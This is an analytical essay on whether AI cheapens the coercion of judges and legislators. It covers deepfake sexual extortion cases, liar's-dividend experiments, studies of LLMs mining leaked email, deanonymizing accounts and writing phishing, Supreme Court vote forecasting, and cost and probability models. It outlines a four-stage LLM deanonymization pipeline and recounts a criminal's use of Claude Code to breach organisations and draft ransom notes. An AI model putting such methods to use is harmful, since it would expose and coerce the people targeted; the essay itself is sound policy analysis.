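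In Hong Kong, the sender posed as a private investigator who "only wants money, not trouble" (South China Morning Post, *Hong Kong police investigate emails containing fake images of lawmakers*). One legislator said he did not take the email seriously. The Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies* describes the image alterations as crude. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the Next Target?* reported the councillors' complaints in South Korea, where police thought that other victims might have kept quiet. City University of Hong Kong's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2025) reports that the same kind of email reached several places, including Taiwan, from November 2024, and that the main targets were officials, civil servants and professors. Macau's security chief confirmed that legislators and officials there had also received the emails, but said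 that similar blackmail had occurred more than ten years earlier and that only the use of AI was new (Macau Daily Times).

The emails to officials in November 2024 asked for money. None of those described here asked for a vote, a resignation or a ruling.

When faked sexual material had a political purpose, the people behind it published it without demanding anything. Just before Taiwan's election in January 2024, sex videos that seemed to show two legislators of the ruling party, Hung Shen-han and Lo Chih-cheng, spread online. OECD's *Foreign Deepfake Porn Videos Target Taiwanese Legislators in Election Interference* (2024) calls both videos fake and mentions allegations that networks backed by China had spread them. In December 2025, Reuters' *Exiled Hong Kong Democracy Activists Targeted by Fake Sexualized Images* (2025) reported that Australian and British police were investigating fake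 sexual images of two exiled activists. One of them, the former Hong Kong legislator Ted Hui, suspects groups loyal to Beijing, according to The Star's *Exiled Hong Kong democracy activists say they're targeted by fake sexualised images* (2025). Hui no longer has a vote in Hong Kong, so the sender was almost certainly not trying to influence how he votes.

A government that used a faked sexual image to coerce an official's vote would probably send it only to that official. If the threat worked, neither side would have any reason to report it. Public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens.

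### Why these emails would be a poor way to win a vote

The Singapore letters show that extortion can be profitable even when almost everyone refuses to pay. One victim lost $20,000, which averages about $118 for each of the 170 letters reported, far more than a letter costs to print and post. But that victim is the only one of the 170 recipients, or about 0.6 per cent, known to have paid. The true share may be higher, because people who pay are less likely to go to the police. Even if it were ten times higher, a leader who needed one particular judge to give in would fail about 94 times in 100.

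Refusals also matter much more to a government than to a gang abroad. The gang loses nothing when a minister denounces it on Facebook, but a government that threatens a judge runs a large risk of being exposed, because the judge may be able to show that the picture is fake and may guess who sent it.

The mass mailings were easy to dismiss partly because anyone who compared two of the emails could see the same bed and the same body with a different head, and because each public complaint warned the next recipient. A video made for one official would not have this weakness. It could show a hotel where the official really stayed, on the date of the stay, and it would look much better than the crude pictures of 2024. Getting these details right would require travel records or surveillance, which governments have and ordinary blackmailers usually don't. The Colombian agency DAS, for example, knew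 which judges had taken a charter flight to Neiva and who had paid for it.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Once people know that pictures can be faked, a guilty politician can claim that a real one is fake. The benefit of such a lie is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

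In five studies, participants learned of one of four real scandals involving American politicians. Of these participants, 11,820 read about the scandal and another 3,467, in two of the studies, watched it on video. Some then saw a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents to rally supporters. For comparison, others saw a plain denial, an apology or no response. The researchers then asked how much participants supported the politician, whether they believed the story and how much they trusted the media.

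Both kinds of lie raised support for the politician among people of different parties when the report was written. Calling a report fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a plain denial. It mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video studies. A fact-check can also remove the politician's gain.

The lie did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and it generally did not change their trust in the media. Some participants may have supported the politician while still believing the story, perhaps because the lie gave them an excuse to stay loyal. This matters for compromat because an official who fears losing office cares more about keeping people's support than about whether they believe the story.

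Schiff and colleagues submitted their article in April 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so participants had good reason to trust a video more than a written report. If people now know that a video can be made from a few photographs, they may treat it more like text, and a politician's false claim that a real video is fake would work better. That is a guess, which the experiments could not test. The participants were also ordinary citizens answering a survey, while a party leader deciding whether to drop a candidate, or a judge's colleagues, would have more time and information.

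Two cases from Taiwan show how hard it can be to establish whether intimate images are real. Lo Chih-cheng said that the video of him was a deepfake (Focus Taiwan's *DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024)). He may well have been right, but prosecutors closed the case in August 2024, seven months after the election, because they could not easily trace a foreign internet address, according to a headline in OECD's *Foreign deepfake video targeting Taiwanese candidate Luo Zhizheng sparks election controversy* (2024). In February 2025 a commentator used intimate pictures of the businessman Robert Tsao to accuse him of an affair. Another commentator defended Tsao by replying that, according to ChatGPT, the pictures were probably AI-made, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. A chatbot's output is weak evidence either way.

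### Whether fakes make compromat stronger or weaker

Fakes let a blackmailer threaten people who have done nothing wrong. Before, a judge with no sexual secrets was safe from sexual blackmail unless somebody set a trap. Now a blackmailer needs only a video that enough people would believe, or one that would hurt the judge's family even if nobody believed it. In Taiwan, the videos of the legislators appeared days before the vote, when there was little time to refute them.

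On the other hand, fakes make real material easier to deny, so an official has less to fear from a real video if many people will assume it is fake. In 2019, well before the current software, the Pakistani judge Arshad Malik already claimed that a secret sexual video of him was doctored, and no court ever settled whether it was.

Both effects fit the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, in which a threat lowers the necessary bribe by the size of the threat. Suppose that an official wants 80 to vote against conscience, and that a damaging video would do the official 100 worth of harm if everybody believed it. Before convincing fakes, 90 per cent of people would have believed a real video, so the threat was worth 90 and no bribe was needed. After fakes become common, only 50 per cent believe it, and the necessary bribe rises to 30. An official without secrets used to require the full 80, but a fake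 that 30 per cent would believe lowers the bribe to 50. The table shows the total cost to a leader facing a court where one judge has a real secret on film and the others have none.

| Votes needed | Cost before convincing fakes | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 + 80 = 80 | 30 + 50 = 80 |
| 3 | 0 + 80 + 80 = 160 | 30 + 50 + 50 = 130 |

The figures are invented, and different ones would make the two columns cross at a different point. But fakes help most when the leader needs several votes or a particular judge who has no secrets. They hurt a leader who already has a real tape of the only official the leader needs.

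The calculation also assumes that an official who gives in will be left alone, which is doubtful with a fake. Handing over the only copy of a real tape ends the threat, but a blackmailer who deletes a fake can make another the next day, and so can anyone else. An official therefore gains little by obeying a blackmailer who controls only the file. A government that controls the main newspapers and TV channels can make a more valuable promise, because it can keep any such video out of the news. It could also smear an official without a video, as the tabloids on Montesinos's payroll did for years.

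How much a denial helps depends on what other evidence exists. Alberto Kouri, taped taking $15,000 from Montesinos, said the money was a loan. Today he could say the tape was fake, but investigators might still find a receipt, a signed promise to change parties and a bookkeeper willing to testify. In Colombia, appointment papers, promissory notes and telephone records supported Yidis Medina's account. A sexual encounter rarely leaves such records, so convincing fakes probably weaken real sexual tapes more than they weaken proof of a bribe. They weaken financial records least, because a lender or tax office usually has its own copy. Lisa Cook's lawyers could argue about what she meant by a mortgage form, but calling the form a deepfake would not have helped.

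## How much AI lowers the cost of finding damaging information

Real documents are harder to deny than faked videos, but somebody has to find the damaging ones among thousands that are harmless. Since 2024, researchers have measured the cost of using an LLM for several parts of this search. They tested their tools on old company emails, forum users and university staff. None of the researchers looked for the secrets of a judge or legislator, so applying the results to officials is an inference.

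### Reading half a million emails

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, about half a million emails sent and received by 150 of its employees became public. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used these emails as a stand-in for stolen mail in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They ran two kinds of search, one much more expensive than the other.

The cheap search looked for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers. An ordinary scanning tool searched the archive for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but about 30% of its hits were wrong. Searching with small LLMs cost $60 to $100. An LLM found more than 600 passwords, and fewer than 5% of its hits were wrong.

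The expensive search is closer to what a blackmailer would want. The researchers grouped the emails by employee, gave each group to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. In one man's mail, it identified his wife and a colleague with whom he was having an affair, although the clues were scattered over many emails and the question had not mentioned affairs. No other model they tried found this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, compared with $60 to $100 for the search that would have found a list of passwords but not the affair.

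Software can evidently do this kind of reading, but the experiment doesn't show how thoroughly, because nobody knows how many other secrets the archive contains. The emails have also been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have been trained on them or on articles about them. Prices were falling fast. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

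LLMs can also search audio and scanned documents, which ordinary tools handle badly. Carlini and colleagues spent at most $15 running a model over 680 recordings from Enron, about 23 hours of talk. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which two men seem to arrange a false reason for a shutdown. A model also found 708 genuine social security numbers in nearly 84,000 scanned pages of government files on the John F. Kennedy assassination. Standard text-recognition software combined with a scanning tool found 142.

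A search for private financial documents among a million images from the web had worse results. The model flagged 210 images, but only 12 contained what the researchers were looking for. At that rate, a person has to check 17 or 18 flagged images for each real find.

### Who gains from cheaper reading

Criminals have so far had to choose between attacking many people and attacking a few people well. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, can reach millions of people, but the demand is the same for everyone. An attack tailored to one victim can earn far more but takes hours of skilled work, so criminals reserve it for rich targets. Carlini and colleagues argue that LLMs remove the need to choose, because they can read each victim's files and find what that person would pay most to keep private.

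Suppose one person in ten would pay $500 to keep a secret in their email hidden, so a stolen mailbox is worth $50 on average to a criminal. If an analyst charges $1,000 to read each mailbox, the criminal loses an average of $950 per mailbox. If an LLM reads each one for $30, roughly the cost per employee of the expensive Enron search, the criminal gains an average of $20 for every mailbox they steal.

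For the same reason, the researchers expected governments to benefit little. A state with a few valuable targets can already assign as many people to each one as it needs. This argument is convincing for a single judge. Colombia's DAS reportedly recorded 1,900 of Iván Velásquez's calls. If those calls were about as long as the Enron recordings, an LLM could have searched them at the same price per call for around $40, but the DAS managed without one.

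The argument is weaker for a state that wants to watch a whole population. Pakistan's interception system could pick up an estimated 670,000 hours of talk each day. At the Enron price of 65 cents an hour, searching it all would cost about $440,000 a day, or $5.50 for each of the 80,000 listeners it would replace. Where wages are low, that might save little on pay. The government would gain more from not having to find 80,000 listeners and trust them to keep quiet.

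Israel's army wanted an LLM for intelligence work even though it already had many intelligence staff. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the army's Unit 8200 was training a model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians. The model was meant to let officers ask questions about particular people instead of searching for keywords. The unit built its own because existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one put the training material at 100 billion words. An intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader had already discussed it at a conference in Tel Aviv.

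The reporters could not establish whether the army had started to use the model, which was still in training in the second half of 2024. The army was already using smaller language models to transcribe, translate and sort calls. Intelligence sources said these smaller models had considerably increased the number of arrests in the West Bank, because commanders could now pick suspects from the material themselves. The army did not answer detailed questions and said only that it used such tools in "a rigorous process led by professionals".

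More than ten years earlier, former soldiers of Unit 8200 had testified that they monitored civilians with no link to militant groups to collect material for blackmail, such as debts, illnesses or sexual orientation. An LLM that answers questions about named people could speed up that work. But no source told +972 Magazine that anyone had used the LLM for blackmail, and the people under surveillance were not officials whose votes could block the Israeli government.

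A state that rents computing power from a foreign company also takes a risk, as Poland did when it bought Pegasus. Israel's Unit 8200 had stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud service. After another investigation by the same three outlets, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

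### Finding an official's anonymous accounts

Some of what people want to keep private is already online, posted from accounts under false names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can connect such accounts to their owners.

One study covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It named 226 people correctly, or 67 per cent, named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for nearly all the others. About 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. The process cost $1 to $4 per person.

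These users were easier to identify than most people who post under a false name, because they had said publicly who they were and had no reason to be vague about their employer, city or projects. A judge who writes anonymously about a drinking problem would presumably be more careful. In a more realistic test, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with some personal details removed. It got nine right, as far as the researchers could tell.

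For larger experiments, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed procedure in four stages.

1. Extract. An LLM turns everything a person has posted into a short description of their work, interests and circumstances.
2. Search. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and picks out the closest candidates.
3. Reason. An LLM compares these candidates with the person and chooses one of them or none.
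4. Calibrate. Each match gets a confidence score, and the user discards matches below a chosen threshold.

In one of these experiments, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the owners' accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News, just as someone investigating a known official would start with the person and look for their accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of matches were correct, the first two stages alone found 4.4 per cent of the accounts, and adding the LLM comparison raised this to 45.1 per cent. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

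The procedure linked far fewer users when they had revealed less. At the same threshold, it linked only 2.8 per cent of users across different film forums on Reddit. At a looser threshold, where 90 per cent of matches were correct, it linked 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all these experiments, there was also an account to find, but many judges probably have none. Suppose that 50 of 500 officials have an anonymous account, and that the program finds 22 of them but wrongly matches nine of the other 450 officials (2 per cent) to a stranger's account. Nine of its 31 matches, or nearly three in ten, are then wrong. A stricter threshold reduces the share of wrong matches but also finds fewer accounts. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if hardly anyone had a matching account, keeping 90 per cent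 of the matches correct would mean finding only about 9 per cent of the accounts.

Mistakes of this kind are more serious for a government than for an advertiser, because an agent who confronts a judge with a stranger's posts gains no leverage and reveals the operation. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use the method against dissidents, journalists and activists. But a government can often simply order a domestic website's company to hand over an account owner's details.

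### Getting into a mailbox

A common way to get into somebody's private messages is spear phishing, which means sending an email written for that particular person to get them to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Two experiments that measured how often people click on links in such emails when AI writes them had rather different results.

| Kind of email | Clicks in the 2024 experiment (101 volunteers) | Clicks in the 2026 experiment (7,741 employees) |
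|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | About 4% |
| Targeted, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, by people | 54% | 24.2% |

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran the first experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited volunteers around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing. Each volunteer named their institution and field, an AI agent looked them up and compiled a profile, and an LLM wrote them a personal email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases.

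The tie between AI and human experts in that experiment is weak evidence that they are equally good. Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click moved the result by four percentage points. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Volunteers expecting a study's emails probably click more readily than people at work.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to ordinary employees of a university as part of its security training. Their program started with only email addresses and found public information on about half of the staff. Each AI-written email took 45 seconds of computing and cost about three cents. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people and got more than twice as many clicks per email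 as the program did.

*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, suggests that real attacks would be more effective because the researchers used small models and had warned the staff beforehand. That is plausible, but the university had also switched off its spam filter for the study's emails, which made the attack easier.

Judges and legislators resemble the employees with the most public information about them, who clicked on the AI's emails about half as often as other staff. Czybik and colleagues noticed that the longer a profile was, the less of it the LLM used in the email, which made the message less personal and may explain the lower click rate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reported that people in a user study of 35 AI-written emails found the more personal ones less suspicious, which fits this explanation. But well-known people may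 simply be more careful about email.

An attacker can also reach an official through assistants and relatives. If someone emails five assistants and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 41 per cent at the AI's rate and 75 per cent at the human researcher's rate. Writing the five emails by hand takes 35 minutes. A government targeting one important judge would still do better to use a person, although newer models may have closed the gap. AI has the advantage when there are many targets. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work in which a researcher had an LLM write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, for a few cents each, but did not send them.

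After a click, the attacker must still get a password or install software, and criminals have used AI for those steps too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations and steal their data. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, hospitals and religious institutions. Claude Code searched the internet for poorly protected systems, helped the criminal get into them, and sorted the stolen files by what they might be worth. It then used the victims' finances to work out ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 and wrote the threatening notes.

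The criminal's plans for making money included extorting individuals whose data was in the files, such as an organisation's major donors. Anthropic does not report that anyone carried out these plans or that any victim paid. The company banned the accounts, and its report is the only source on the case. The criminal also took whatever was badly protected, whereas a leader who needs one judge's messages cannot switch to an easier target if the judge's phone is secure.

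### Predicting the deciding vote

An operation to pressure officials has to start by choosing the right person, a task at which simple rules and human experts have long rivalled AI. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) presents a statistical model tested on nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court rulings, using only information available before each decision. The model correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of the outcomes and 71.9 per cent of the individual votes.

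In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained an LLM on court documents and oral arguments from 2010 onwards and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The Supreme Court mostly takes cases to overturn the lower court's ruling, so a rule that always predicts reversal does well.

| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
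| Method of Katz and colleagues, rerun | 68% | 73% to 75% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human forecasters on the website FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% |

The term had only 56 cases, so the model's lead was about five cases over the simple rule and about three over people. People predicted individual votes better, but they could wait until just before each ruling and follow the news. The model was most accurate for Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, predicting 86 per cent of their votes correctly. Sotomayor has said that AI forecasts show the justices to be "way too predictable", according to Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*.

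General-purpose LLMs can mislead a vote buyer about whether one justice's vote will decide a case. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' accuracy came from the justices' usual ideological positions. The models also predicted too many divided rulings, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. A false forecast of a 5-4 ruling makes one justice look pivotal when no single vote would change the outcome. Forecasts of the margin can also differ between tools. National Law Review published forecasts by three legal AI tools for a pending case, and all three predicted a reversal, two by 5-4 and the third by 7-2.

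Feldman, who writes about court statistics, points out that a model may predict most votes in a case correctly and still get the outcome wrong if it is wrong about the pivotal members of the majority. People also forecast cases for free. Competitors on FantasySCOTUS together got 94.74 per cent of cases right in the latest term, up from 76 per cent the year before, according to the Civitas Institute, which suggests that some terms are easier to predict than others.

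Legislators are easier to predict because most vote with their party. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) combines voting records from several countries with details of each bill and legislator, and reports up to 85 per cent precision for individual votes and up to 84 per cent accuracy for the fate of bills. But a buyer is looking for the few legislators who will break with their party. In Mexico's Senate in September 2024, predicting that every senator would vote with their own side would have been right for 126 of the 127 votes cast, all except Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez's.

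Forecasts might be more useful for local councils and lower courts, but these bodies leave less data to learn from. If the data include only a few similar cases decided by a particular judge, a model has little basis for predicting that judge's decision.

### What it would cost to screen 500 officials

The measurements allow a rough estimate for 500 officials, about as many as sit in a large parliament. It makes these assumptions:

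- Each official has about 3,300 emails, the average in the Enron archive, or 1.67 million in total.
- An analyst spends 30 seconds on each email and costs $40 an hour.
- An LLM reads the mail of 150 people for $5,000, a figure chosen to fit the "several thousand" dollars that the search for Enron's secrets would have cost.
- The LLM flags ten passages per official, and an analyst spends 15 minutes checking each one.
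- Copying an official's phone costs $12,000, the sum a Polish justice ministry fund paid per target towards Pegasus, and yields the same amount of text.

The working speeds, the wage and the number of flagged passages are guesses.

| | Analysts only | LLM, checked by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | $556,000 (13,900 hours) | $17,000 |
| Checking | Included in the reading | $50,000 (1,250 hours) |
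| Total if the government already holds the texts | $556,000 | $67,000 |
| Copying 500 phones | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Total if it has to copy the phones | $6,556,000 | $6,067,000 |

If the government already holds the texts, the LLM lowers the cost by about 88 per cent and cuts the work from nearly nine years of one person's time to less than ten months. Most of the remaining cost is for checking, so even a free LLM would reduce the total only from $67,000 to $50,000. The comparison depends heavily on how carefully the analysts read. If they skim each email in five seconds, their work costs only $93,000, but they would surely miss an affair that becomes apparent only from many messages read together.

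An analyst would need 28 hours for one official, at a cost of $1,100. The LLM and two and a half hours of checking would cost about $130. Saving less than $1,000 would hardly matter to a government that needs a single vote.

If the government has to copy the phones first, the LLM saves only about 7 per cent of the total cost. Phishing would be much cheaper, if it worked. Sending one AI-written email to each of the 500 would cost $15, and 50 would click if they responded at the same rate as the university's employees. But if each of the other 450 had just a 1 per cent chance of recognising the attack and making it public, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 99 per cent.

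The search may also find very little. In the Enron emails, the model uncovered one affair among 150 employees. At that rate, screening 500 officials would turn up three or four affairs. A leader who needs any one of 43 opposition senators, as in Mexico, would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one affair among them, while a leader who needs one particular judge would have a chance below 1 per cent. The true rate could be much higher, since the model may have missed other affairs and people have other kinds of secrets.

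## What AI makes cheaper, and where that would shorten erosion

An LLM can cut the cost of screening officials' files by almost 90% if the government already holds the files. That would speed up democratic erosion only if a lack of people to read files had held back earlier operations. In most of the cases from Peru to the United States, the people applying pressure lacked something else.

### The cases compared

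| Body and date | Votes short | Leverage | Who exposed or alleged it | Did the official yield? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, Constitutional Tribunal, 1997 | Unclear: three votes and four abstentions sufficed to bar a third term | Alleged wiretaps and threats; a reopened case against a judge's husband | Delia Revoredo, the judge | No | Congress dismissed three judges |
| Peru, Congress, 2000 | 10 of 120 | Monthly bribes | Montesinos's bookkeeper, who took a tape | Yes, 12 members switched | Fujimori fell within months |
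| Colombia, House committee, 2004 | 1 of 35 | Public jobs, a notary's office, a threat to take back a seat | Yidis Medina, one of the two members | Yes | A second term for Uribe; convictions years later |
| Colombia, Supreme Court, 2007 to 2009 | No particular vote | Bugging, bank records | The magazine Semana | No known case | Convictions of intelligence officials |
| India, Election Commission, 2019 | None: two colleagues had outvoted Ashok Lavasa | Possible spyware; tax inquiries into his family | Journalists with a leaked list | No sign of it | He left for a bank post |
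| Poland, judges, 2018 to 2019 | No particular vote | Personnel files, a smear letter | Emilia Szmydt, who had spread the abuse | No known case | A deputy minister lost his post |
| Mexico, Senate, 2024 | 1 of 128 | Alleged relief from prosecution | Opposition politicians | Voted yes, denies pressure from Morena | Voters elect all judges |
| Pakistan, Islamabad High Court, letter of 2024 | 1 of 3 in the clearest incident | Alleged abduction, threats and hidden cameras | Six judges | Apparently not | Transfers of three of the six |
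| Pakistan, Senate, 2024 | 1 of 96 | Alleged abduction and threats | The leader of the two senators' party | Both voted yes, reason disputed | Politicians gained more say over judges |
| Pakistan, Senate, 2025 | 2 of 96 | None shown | Nobody | Two opposition senators voted yes | A new constitutional court |
| United States, Federal Reserve, 2025 to 2026 | 7 of 12 for a rate cut | Mortgage papers | Bill Pulte, who published the accusation | No | Lisa Cook remains; hearing due |

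There is no known case yet of AI finding compromising material that decided a vote of this kind. Officials in Peru's Congress and Colombia's House committee did give in to leverage, but both governments relied mainly on money or jobs. According to the news site Colombia Reports, Teodolindo Avendaño admitted receiving $80,000 after missing the committee vote but denied it was a bribe. Three other rows of the table involve searches of bank records, personnel files and mortgage papers, but nobody has traced a changed vote to any of these searches.

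The table probably understates blackmail, which leaves fewer records than bribery and which officials who give in rarely report.

The Mexican vote is hard to classify. Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez told the Senate that Morena had not pressured him and that his own party had used "threats and aggression". Mexico News Daily reported that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said his government had negotiated "absolutely nothing" with Yunes's family, though Morena's Senate leader had "possibly" spoken to them. But The San Juan Daily Star reported that opposition legislators had complained of threats, blackmail and offers of bribes days before the vote, before there was a defeat to excuse.

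Pakistan's 2025 vote is equally unclear. The coalition had 62 of the 64 senators it needed, according to The Standard's *Senate Passes 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill*. Saifullah Abro of the opposition party PTI cast one of the other two votes. He announced his resignation and said he had "voted only for" the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, according to Dawn's *Govt manoeuvres 27th Amendment passage through Senate*. He may have voted out of conviction, out of fear or as part of a bargain.

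### What changes in each of the five tasks

Finding the pivotal official rarely took much effort. In late May 2004, the editors of Noticias Uno, a Colombian television news programme, identified three undecided members of the House committee, including Medina and Avendaño, according to Corte Suprema de Justicia's *SP4250-2015* (2015). AI adds little to this, since human forecasters still predict individual votes better than Stiglitz's model. It could help more with local councillors and lower-court judges.

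AI makes reading much cheaper and makes some material searchable for the first time. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the Enron documents, half of them containing passwords, into ten languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, an ordinary scanning tool found only 21 passwords. The number an LLM found varied by no more than 6 per cent between languages. An agency that works in Bengali may therefore gain more from LLMs than one that works in English, although translated documents are easier to process than real speech.

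Photographs are another example. Carlini and colleagues ran an open-source model over 540 pictures that one of them had taken with a phone, then had a second model summarise the results. The two models identified the researcher's relatives, with birth dates and addresses from scanned documents, and found medical information on an invoice. A person could have found the same things by looking through the pictures. Lermen and colleagues likewise say that the models in their own experiments use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at a lower cost.

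Somebody still has to get hold of the phone, the tax file or the recording. In Islamabad, someone had to enter a judge's home to hide cameras there. AI can write an email that tricks an assistant into giving up a password, but the Polish and Pakistani states already had tools that did not depend on anyone making a mistake.

AI helps less with gaining leverage over officials than with gathering information about them, because a search may find nothing to use. Colombia's intelligence agency, the DAS, obtained judges' bank records and found no link to crime, and a reported search of Todd Blanche's mortgages found nothing wrong. AI can fake a sexual video of an official who has no secrets, but the existence of such fakes also makes real videos easier to deny, an effect called the liar's dividend. AI also cannot create a job in a public clinic to offer as an inducement, or make a grand jury indict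 Letitia James.

A bribe or threat has to come from someone the official believes. Carlini and colleagues suggest that malicious software could copy a victim's writing style to deceive the victim's contacts, which might get an attacker into a mailbox. Medina spoke to the interior minister and the head of the president's office, who could give her what they promised. An anonymous email could not have been as convincing. According to the judgment's account of the facts, Uribe also privately asked her for her support in return for posts. The court had no jurisdiction over him, and he said in 2008 that his government "doesn't buy consciences", according to MercoPress' *Colombian president said his gov. doesn't buy consciences* (2008).

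AI makes it very cheap to check compliance when that only requires listening and reading. Montesinos employed people to transcribe television news around the clock. At the price of the Enron recordings, about 65 cents an hour, an LLM could follow five channels all day for about $80. It could also read every ruling by several hundred lower-court judges and flag those who technically obeyed but wrote rulings too narrow to be useful. Checking a roll-call vote doesn't require AI, because the votes are already public. If the ballot is secret and nobody recorded individual votes, AI could still guess at them from intercepted conversations, which would weaken the protection that secrecy gives in Dal Bó's model.

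### A court one vote short

Suppose a leader needs a ruling from a nine-judge court with four loyal judges. Each of the other five has a 30 per cent chance of having a secret that would work as a threat, and we assume for now that every judge gives in when threatened. If the leader's agency finds only 20 per cent of such secrets, it has a 6 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.2) of finding one about each of these judges. The chance that it finds nothing on any of the five is 0.94⁵, or about 73 per cent, which leaves a 27 per cent chance of gaining at least one vote.

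If AI raises the share of secrets found to 80 per cent, the chance of gaining each judge's vote becomes 24 per cent, and the chance of gaining at least one vote is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 per cent. The table also shows what happens if half of the judges refuse, and if the leader needs more votes. Under a rule that required seven votes of nine, for example, the leader would need to gain three.

| Votes to gain | All yield, 20% of secrets found | All yield, 80% found | Half refuse, 20% found | Half refuse, 80% found |
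|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 75% | 14% | 47% |
| 2 | 3% | 35% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 9% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The improvement is large when one vote has to change but makes almost no practical difference when three do. It is also smaller if only one of the five judges could plausibly change sides, with the chance rising from 6 to 24 per cent. Even a perfect search would fail about 17 per cent of the time, because none of the five would have a usable secret.

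The table leaves out the risk of exposure when a judge refuses. Suppose that half the judges would refuse and that the agency threatens them one at a time, stopping when one gives in. With better searches, the chance that the first judge it threatens gives in rises from 13 to 37 per cent. The chance that this judge refuses rises by the same amount, because better searches lead to more threats but don't change how judges respond to them.

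The calculation assumes that whether one judge has a secret, whether the agency finds it and whether the judge gives in are all unrelated to what happens with the other four. That is probably not true of real judges. All their secrets might be in one archive, which the agency can search either completely or not at all. If it has an 80 per cent chance of being able to search the archive, the chance of gaining at least one vote falls from 75 to 67 per cent, while the chance of gaining at least three rises from 9 to 13 per cent. Judges also talk to each other, and six of them in Islamabad signed a single letter. A judge may find it easier to refuse after a colleague has refused, and harder after a colleague has been ruined.

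The least certain assumption is that AI would produce so large an improvement. Analysts could read the email of all five judges for roughly $5,600, which a government that badly wanted the ruling would have paid long ago. To help much more than analysts do, AI would have to find things they miss, or let the government search material it does not dare to show them. If analysts already found 60 per cent of the secrets and AI raised this to 80 per cent, the chance of gaining one vote would rise only from 63 to 75 per cent.

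### When gaining a vote saves time

A leader who cannot sway a judge may still get the ruling later, once a seat opens or a new law adds seats. The average time saved by better searches is therefore the increase in the chance of success multiplied by the wait that success avoids. If the next vacancy is 24 months away, raising the chance from 27 to 75 per cent saves about eleven and a half months on average, or eight months if half the judges refuse. If the leader can pack the court within two months, the saving is about one month. These figures are upper limits because they assume that a threat works at once and that a failed threat does the leader no harm.

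When judges have secure tenure, a government must wait longer to replace them, so leverage over a sitting judge is more valuable. Tenure was not secure in several of the cases. Peru's Congress dismissed three judges, and Pakistan's government gained the power to transfer judges without their consent. Mexico's reform opened more than 6,500 judgeships to election, according to Reuters' *Mexican Senate approves judicial overhaul in victory for Lopez Obrador* (2024). In all three countries, leverage over judges mattered less once the government had the votes in the legislature.

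The size of the body matters too. Mexico's coalition could have used any of 43 senators. With a 6 per cent chance of a hold on each, it would have had a 93 per cent chance of a hold on at least one, so a better search could hardly have helped. The same search of five judges would usually find no hold on any of them. AI therefore adds most on a court or commission where the leader is one vote short and has few people to choose from.

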